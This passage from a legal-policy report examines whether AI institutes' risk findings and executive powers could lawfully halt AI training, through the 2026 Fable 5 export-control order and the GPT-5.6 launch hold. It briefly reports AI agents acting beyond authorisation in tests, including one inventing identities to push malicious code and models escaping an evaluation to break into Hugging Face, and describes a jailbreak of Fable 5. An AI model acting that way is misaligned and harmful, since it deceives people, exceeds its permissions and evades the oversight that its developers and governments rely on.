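# Could an AI institute's risk finding and executive emergency powers lawfully halt AI training?

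## An institute that advises and a government that can order

Several governments run institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangers such as skill at cyberattacks. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the Cabinet Office. Their researchers can tell a government that a model looks dangerous, but neither institute can order a company to act.

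One proposed design for stopping a dangerous AI project builds on the division between the institute's advisory role and the government's power to give orders. The institute would issue a risk finding, a formal statement that a model or training run poses a stated danger, with the evidence. A president or minister would then use emergency or national security law to enforce a halt order, a legally binding instruction to stop training. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that set a model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. In principle, the design needs no new regulator, but it does need a law that applies to training runs, and most of the candidates were written long before anyone trained a large AI model.

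The case for separating the power to advise from the power to order begins with expertise. Judging a model takes specialists whom technology companies also want to hire, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has drawn such people into government at lower pay. Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to its parent agency, NIST, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies are probably more willing to be this open when the testers cannot fine them or close them down. Ordering a company to stop work, by contrast, requires someone who can be held accountable for the decision. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that decisions about which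 risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

However, the argument from candour works only while the institute's reports have no consequences. Once a finding can trigger a halt, a developer that shares a half-trained model is handing over evidence that could be used against it, and under a voluntary arrangement it can stop sharing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, would rather combine the powers. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm.

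The separation is also weaker in practice than in design. CAISI works under directives from the commerce secretary. AISI sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office and that a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government took charge of overall AI strategy. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties do not make a finding wrong, but a minister who asked a court to trust one because it came from outside the chain of command would have to explain them.

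### Testing by invitation

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that does not regulate. Its access to models depends on agreements with developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated memorandums. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow it to test in classified settings.

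No company has to sign an agreement with the institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not cover every leading developer. The further review that President Trump set up in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is also voluntary.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". From the start, its staff offered early warnings but declined to certify any system as safe or unsafe, and developers kept the decision to release, as the trade association techUK (2024) explained. The government said in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that testing would come first and then inform a regulatory framework. Three years later, the Business, Innovation,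 Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

AISI's work of late July 2026 suggests what a risk finding might rest on. The institute put AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, through 122 cyber test runs over four days. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' own cyber filters to see the most that the models could do. That is a sensible way to look for danger, but a company's lawyers could point out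 that ordinary customers never get the system that AISI tested.

AISI's access to models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had already declined once within the month to submit a model. AISI had no legal power to demand access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it any would take legislation. Access resumed after 17 days, a long time during a training run.

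Even at its best, this access mostly begins once there is a working model to test. During a long training run, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working but unfinished model, so an institute could test one if the developer handed it over. CAISI's unreleased models may include some checkpoints. But the access NIST has announced is to models before and after their public release, and its announcement mentions no right to inspect a run in progress or even to know that one has begun. An institute in this position depends on the developer to learn about a danger in a half-trained model.

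AISI's directors provided a British example of the advising half of the design on 29 November 2026, when they told the prime minister that companies were now using AI to build their next models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they wrote that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called themselves highly uncertain. Burnham read both passages to senior members of the Commons the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, a line quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

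Burnham answered with a call for international agreement and a new cabinet committee on AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but he did not order any company to act. He can't be faulted for that, because the passages he read out concern the direction of a whole industry and do not amount to a risk finding about one model. Even if the letter had named a particular training run, he would still have needed a law to act under.

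### What an order might stop

A government could order a company to stop any of four activities: training a model, using it internally, releasing it, or continuing to run it for customers. Internal use includes having the model write software or help build its successor. Release is when outsiders first get the model, either through a service the company operates or as weights that anyone can download. The choice matters because a company can switch off a service, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

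Governments can most easily control the later activities, such as releasing a model. A released model has customers, some of them abroad, who have contracts with the company. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control letter to make Anthropic suspend access to a released model. Commercial law tends to apply when something changes hands, such as when a firm sells a product, ships goods across a border or buys another firm. None of this has to happen during a training run. The company runs its own software on machines and in a building it controls, and nothing has to leave the building for months.

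The law can restrict what happens on private premises. A nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates, and a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens works under strict controls. In each case a legislature passed a statute for that activity, but neither Congress nor Parliament has passed one that requires developers to get permission before training a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. A separate gap on its list covers training, internal use and containment.

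This matters more because a model can be dangerous before its release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a model can do damage during testing. In July 2026, eWeek reported, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out onto the internet during a cyber evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. AISI's directors raise another concern in their letter, that a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

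The line between training and use is also not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of many training runs, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to how well it does, so the model is acting and learning at once. An official drafting a halt order would have to decide whether it covers that stage, and whether the company may keep using the last checkpoint after the run stops. An order that forbade only "deployment" would cover neither.

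### Why the order needs a statute

An American president cannot stop a company's lawful business merely by declaring it dangerous. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman, fearing a weapons shortage, ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

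Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the authority of Congress, express or implied. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
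3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the lowest category because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with strikes and had rejected a general power to seize plants in 1947. A president who halted a training run without a statute would probably argue from the zone of twilight, on the ground that Congress had never addressed AI training and that the danger was too urgent to wait. The argument isn't hopeless, but Truman lost even though the country was at war, faced a possible national shortage, and had an army that depended on the specific industry he seized. A halt order would be much easier to defend if it rested on a statute, so the practical question is whether an existing statute can be read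 to authorize one.

A newer rule, the major questions doctrine, is an obstacle here. Under it, American courts want clear words from Congress before they read a statute as granting the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that a general clause of the Clean Air Act did not grant the power to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

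An order to one developer about one run might look too small to count as a major question. The developer would reply that the court should consider the whole power claimed, not just its first use, because an old statute that lets the president stop this run also lets the president stop every run in the country. The judge's response may well depend on how closely the statute's words fit the order.

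British ministers have been under a similar constraint for longer. In 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, sent messengers to search the house of a writer, John Entick, and seize his papers. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765) the court held the search unlawful because no statute or precedent allowed it, and the judges did not accept state necessity as a substitute. Ministers do keep some powers that need no statute, known as the royal prerogative, including the power to defend the realm. The House of Lords narrowed these powers in *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), a dispute over a hotel that the army had taken for offices in the First World War. It held that where an Act of Parliament covers the same matter, ministers must act under that Act and accept its conditions.

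A British government with a majority can sometimes obtain a power it lacks very quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day so that a minister could direct the running of steelworks whose furnaces were at risk of closing. A prime minister with an alarming report from AISI might try to pass a similar law, but that would not be evidence of how far existing laws extend.

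### A test case

The powers differ so much that it helps to apply each one to the same hypothetical case. On a Monday, the institute reports a dangerous capability in a model halfway through a four-month training run. The developer is a domestic company with some foreign staff and shareholders, and it rents part of its computing from another firm. It has no plans yet to release the model, and it declines the government's request to stop training. Can the government lawfully stop the training by Friday?

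The case involves CAISI and an American developer under American law, and AISI and a British developer under British law. It generously assumes that the institute has obtained a checkpoint, presumably because the developer shared one. Assuming a British developer is even more generous to Britain, since companies headquartered in the United States and China build most of the leading models.

The scenario includes these details because a government's lawyers would look for them. Export law may apply because the developer employs foreign staff, even if it sends nothing abroad. Foreign shareholders may matter under sanctions or investment law. Because the data center is rented, an outside firm could receive an order even if the developer cannot. No release is planned, so the government cannot take the easier course of waiting and blocking publication. The developer's refusal matters because the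 question of legal power would not arise if it agreed to pause.

Each power then faces the same four questions:

1. Does it cover training, or only some other event such as a sale, an export or a release?
2. Who must find what before the government can use it, and what would the institute's risk finding add?
3. How fast does it act?
4. Who reviews the order, and can a court suspend it while the case goes on?

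An emergency order can take effect long before the courts finally decide whether it is lawful. Truman seized the steel mills overnight. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, but an appeal court put that ruling on hold, and the government kept control for most of the eight weeks until the Supreme Court decided. The developer in the test case has about two months of training left, so an unlawful order could block training for nearly all of that time before the developer won in court. A judge could also quickly suspend a lawful order, allowing training to resume while the case continued.

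## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered a company to restrict an advanced AI model for the first time. It used export law, and within five hours the company had taken two models offline worldwide. The order shows how quickly the government can act on a report that a model is dangerous, and how little process it may follow, although it did not concern a training run.

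Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters meant to block hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted partners for use in defensive security.

### Three days on the market

The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to sources in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy's call with the White House was about an unrelated subject.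 Sources in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

Senior officials met on Friday morning and then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They urged him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but he argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify doing so. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, Herrera and Nolan report. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that it now needed a license to export either model or give any foreign national access to it, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

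On paper, Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched the models off for everyone. When Amodei called Lutnick that night to point out that the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

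Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and the two sides negotiated in private. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. He now allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

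Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange for relief from the license rule, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

### What the jailbreak did

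Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its filters should have blocked, but they disagree about how much harm could have followed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied to Axios that it had refused to deal with the problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

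On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about. When the controls ended, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But it said less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. It also said every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

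Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but others shared its view. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

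Anthropic's comparison with other models tested only whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that the same technique could unlock more than that, since Anthropic had called the model's full hacking skills too dangerous for general release. The comparison does not fully address that concern. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those skills and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens a whole class of harmful behavior. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

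The administration had another grievance besides the jailbreak. About two weeks earlier, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer, a global telecom firm, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

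### Who found the danger

Under the proposed design, an institute would have examined the model and issued a risk finding before anyone gave an order. In June, the first evidence came from an investor's researchers. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that White House officials asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities, and the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. That confirmed the jailbreak worked, but it left open the main point in dispute, which was whether the unlocked model was more dangerous than others already on sale.

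It is unclear whether CAISI had any say before the order. Anthropic had worked with several parts of the government, including CAISI, in the weeks before the launch, and it says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. But reporters who reconstructed the events of 11 and 12 June name the NSA as the reviewer and do not mention CAISI. In their accounts, CAISI's researchers first appear at the Commerce Department talks on 15 June, three days after the shutdown.

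Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a different impression to a House committee in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. This could mean that CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before the letter went out, or only that assessing models is generally its job. Kessler also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Commerce can impose a new license requirement by letter without their formal approval.

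CAISI's role is better documented for the period after the models went offline. Anthropic went to Washington hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA told the company its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. The classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

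If Anthropic reported that view fairly, a CAISI finding on 12 June might well have weakened the case for the order. Outsiders cannot check, because CAISI has not published its assessment. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Findings that stay inside the government can inform an order, but they can do little to reassure anyone else that it is justified.

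The Atlantic Council analysis recommends almost exactly the arrangement that was missing from the June controls. CAISI would review models for safety, and BIS could enforce a restriction only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. For a widely used product, the executive would have to find broad and ongoing harm and send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The June controls ended within 30 days, so this limit would not have shortened them. The analysis also acknowledges that CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director, and that linking its reviews to enforcement could make companies less open.

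### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce its power over civilian exports. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some exports require a license. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why a company would comply with an order before challenging it.

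BIS normally announces a new license requirement in a public rule. It can also send an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without rulemaking, and BIS does not publish it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually for named customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. It had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

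Lutnick cited two legal grounds for doing so, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, a part of the 2018 Act. It requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, and it allows interim controls while permanent rules are pending. The section lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control, so Congress evidently expected Commerce to send such letters.

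Before Commerce can rely on section 4817 for the letter, several agencies must jointly identify the technology as emerging or foundational, in a process that includes public comment. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process or on what basis he had bypassed it. If Commerce skipped it, section 4817 looks like a weak basis for the letter. Kessler's statement that no interagency review was required may be right about is-informed letters in general, but it is hard to reconcile with section 4817, which requires interagency review first.

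Lutnick's other ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation that restricts exports that would help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that specific exports need a license because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a service. BIS can do this without a prior interagency identification. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the regulation to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

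Commerce would probably reply that the risk is diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer could borrow or buy an account from a customer in Toronto. This is a reasonable argument for a wide rule, though it would justify restricting almost any useful online product. It also does not explain why the rule covered Anthropic's own vetted staff until 26 June.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export." If a San Francisco company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer working there on a visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. The 2018 Act directly supports this treatment by defining exports to include the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States.

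### Is using a model an export?

A deemed export requires a "release", and the case against the letter is strongest on this point. Broadly, a company releases technology when it lets a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when it passes on the technology in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user types a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights, source code and design stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

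BIS's record supports this reading. In a 2016 rule, it said that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a foreigner who uses software over the internet without receiving the underlying technology or code does not receive an export. Companies have relied on those opinions for years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use, and Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law did not give BIS that power. Courts usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law, so BIS's opinions are probably better evidence.

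Commerce has not published its full argument, but legal scholars have suggested that it could point to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A Chinese laboratory could acquire many of Fable 5's abilities this way without access to its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models, so Anthropic would find it awkward to call the risk imaginary.

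The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover something like the source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. On this view, the risk of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release either. The comparison seems sound for ordinary users. Distillation takes a vast number of queries, so it could justify limits on bulk use much more easily than a ban on one Canadian lawyer with an account.

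Another possible argument is that if a model tells a foreign user how to build an export-controlled hacking tool, the answer may count as technology, which the company has plainly released. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. However, the letter named the two models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To defend a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. That is a factual question, and a published CAISI finding on the filters could have helped either side.

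Experts therefore disagree about whether the order as a whole is lawful. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that he saw "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Commerce did not cite the main alternative legal basis, the emergency-powers statute IEEPA, which has its own exception for informational materials.

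The argument is much weaker for weights, which are the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put some model weights on the control list, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. An is-informed letter does not depend on that list, because section 744.22 covers any item subject to the regulations. If the June letter had covered only weights, Anthropic could have kept serving its customers, and Commerce would have had a far better case.

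### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion, an American company that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction.

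Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on whether they were lawful. Federal judges generally dismiss a case once no order remains to set aside. They make an exception for government acts that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a court to review, and Legion could point out that Lutnick had kept the right to change the requirements. But an agency can often avoid a judgment on an order by withdrawing it within weeks.

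The 2018 Act was also an obstacle for Legion because it exempts export-control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. That review lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, poorly explained or contrary to law. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary requirements for public rulemaking. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, such as one about free speech. It can also argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or entirely outside its powers, but it must then show a much plainer error than ordinary review would require.

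In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker challenged Commerce's decision to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor. The company argued that the 2018 Act did not allow blacklisting for human-rights reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act and had to show a clear violation of a specific statutory command. The court refused to suspend the listing.

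A judge in Legion's case would have had to follow that decision. The argument about releases is mostly that Commerce's interpretation is worse than the alternative, which could be enough to win in ordinary review. Under the stricter test, Commerce might keep its order if its reading was merely doubtful. Legion may have had a better chance with the missing interagency process, if it could persuade the judge that section 4817 requires that step.

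### The same letter against a training run

In the test case, the government has from Monday to Friday to stop a half-finished training run. Commerce could send a letter in time. In June it sent one about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, and Kessler says other departments don't have to sign off.

The letter could require a license before the developer releases the weights, the training code or other technical data to any foreign person. That requirement would be legally stronger than the June order, because the developer's engineers handle the technology itself. Foreign staff without permanent residence could no longer open a checkpoint or read the training code, and colleagues could not brief them on technical details. Rozenshtein warned in June that a rule on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

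The American staff could keep working because the Act regulates exports, and a citizen who trains a model on a computer in Virginia and shows it only to other Americans has not exported anything. The term "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's June letter refers to a change of user or use within a foreign country, such as a resale from one German company to another, and does not cover dealings inside the United States.

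In June, Anthropic had to shut down its service for Americans because it could not tell which of its customers were foreign. A developer ordered to keep foreign engineers off a training run would not have that problem, because an employer knows, or can quickly find out, the immigration status of its own engineers. The developer might have to pause the run for a few days while it changed passwords and reassigned work, possibly longer if the team relied heavily on foreign specialists. The run would then resume with a smaller staff.

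A license rule could cut off any part of the run that uses rented computers abroad, because copying the weights to a data center in another country is an export. If the rented computers are in the United States, the developer would mainly have to keep the provider's foreign technicians away from the weights. Foreign shareholders would make no difference, because owning part of a company does not give them its technology.

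One part of the Act lets Commerce control what American citizens themselves do in relation to a short list of subjects, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services. If the institute had found that the model could help design a biological weapon, a government lawyer might argue that training it further amounts to supporting such a weapon. That would be a bold reading, because the developer is building a general-purpose product and has no weapons maker as a customer. A court would probably want clearer wording before it let Commerce require a license for AI training under a rule about weapons programs.

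The institute's risk finding would be useful to Commerce, but an ordinary one would not establish everything Section 744.22 requires. The regulation requires an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a foreign military intelligence service, while an institute that tests capabilities can report that a model is good at hacking. If the developer has no plans to release the model, Commerce would also need evidence of how a foreign service might obtain it, such as through weak protection of the weights or a recruited employee. A finding that the model might escape its developer's control would be even less relevant to this regulation.

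Given the limits on review, a court would be unlikely to suspend a narrow letter about weights and foreign staff by Friday. It would be more likely to suspend a letter ordering the developer to stop training altogether. The judge would not have to weigh competing readings of "release", because there would be no foreign person on the other side of the transaction. Even the stricter test is meant to catch such a plain excess of power.

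Commerce could still press the developer to pause by writing a letter that also covers the finished model, which the developer could not then offer to foreign customers without permission. Kessler reminded the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to use against developers that stay out of the government's voluntary review. A developer that expects much of its revenue from abroad might agree to pause rather than spend two more months training a model it could sell only to Americans. But it would have no legal duty to pause, and a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research could ignore the threat and keep training.

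## The government's request to hold back GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic, US officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. OpenAI agreed, although the government had issued no order. Government experts tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public 13 days later. The episode resembles the proposed design, except that officials relied on a request instead of a legal order while they finished their review.

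### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. Models above a certain threshold count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show these models to the government before release.

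The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. They consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's role is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the institute's new name. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the central judgment about what counts as a covered model. The order concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never qualify.

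Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that some people involved wanted to make the review mandatory, but David Sacks secured a shorter window and a voluntary review. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

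The clause means only that this section of the order does not authorize licensing, and another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order. A developer could not have sued over a breach anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### The limited launch

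Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. A source told Axios that they stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

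OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", but said it was cooperating because this looked like the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

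In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reached the highest category of cyber risk. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack when given the code of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but it did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. That makes the government's wish for more testing easier to understand, even if OpenAI disliked how the government pursued it.

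CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", but *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders. Altman did not say what the many changes were. Outsiders therefore know that the launch waited for the tests, but not what CAISI found or whether the changes made the model safer.

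### The unpublished framework

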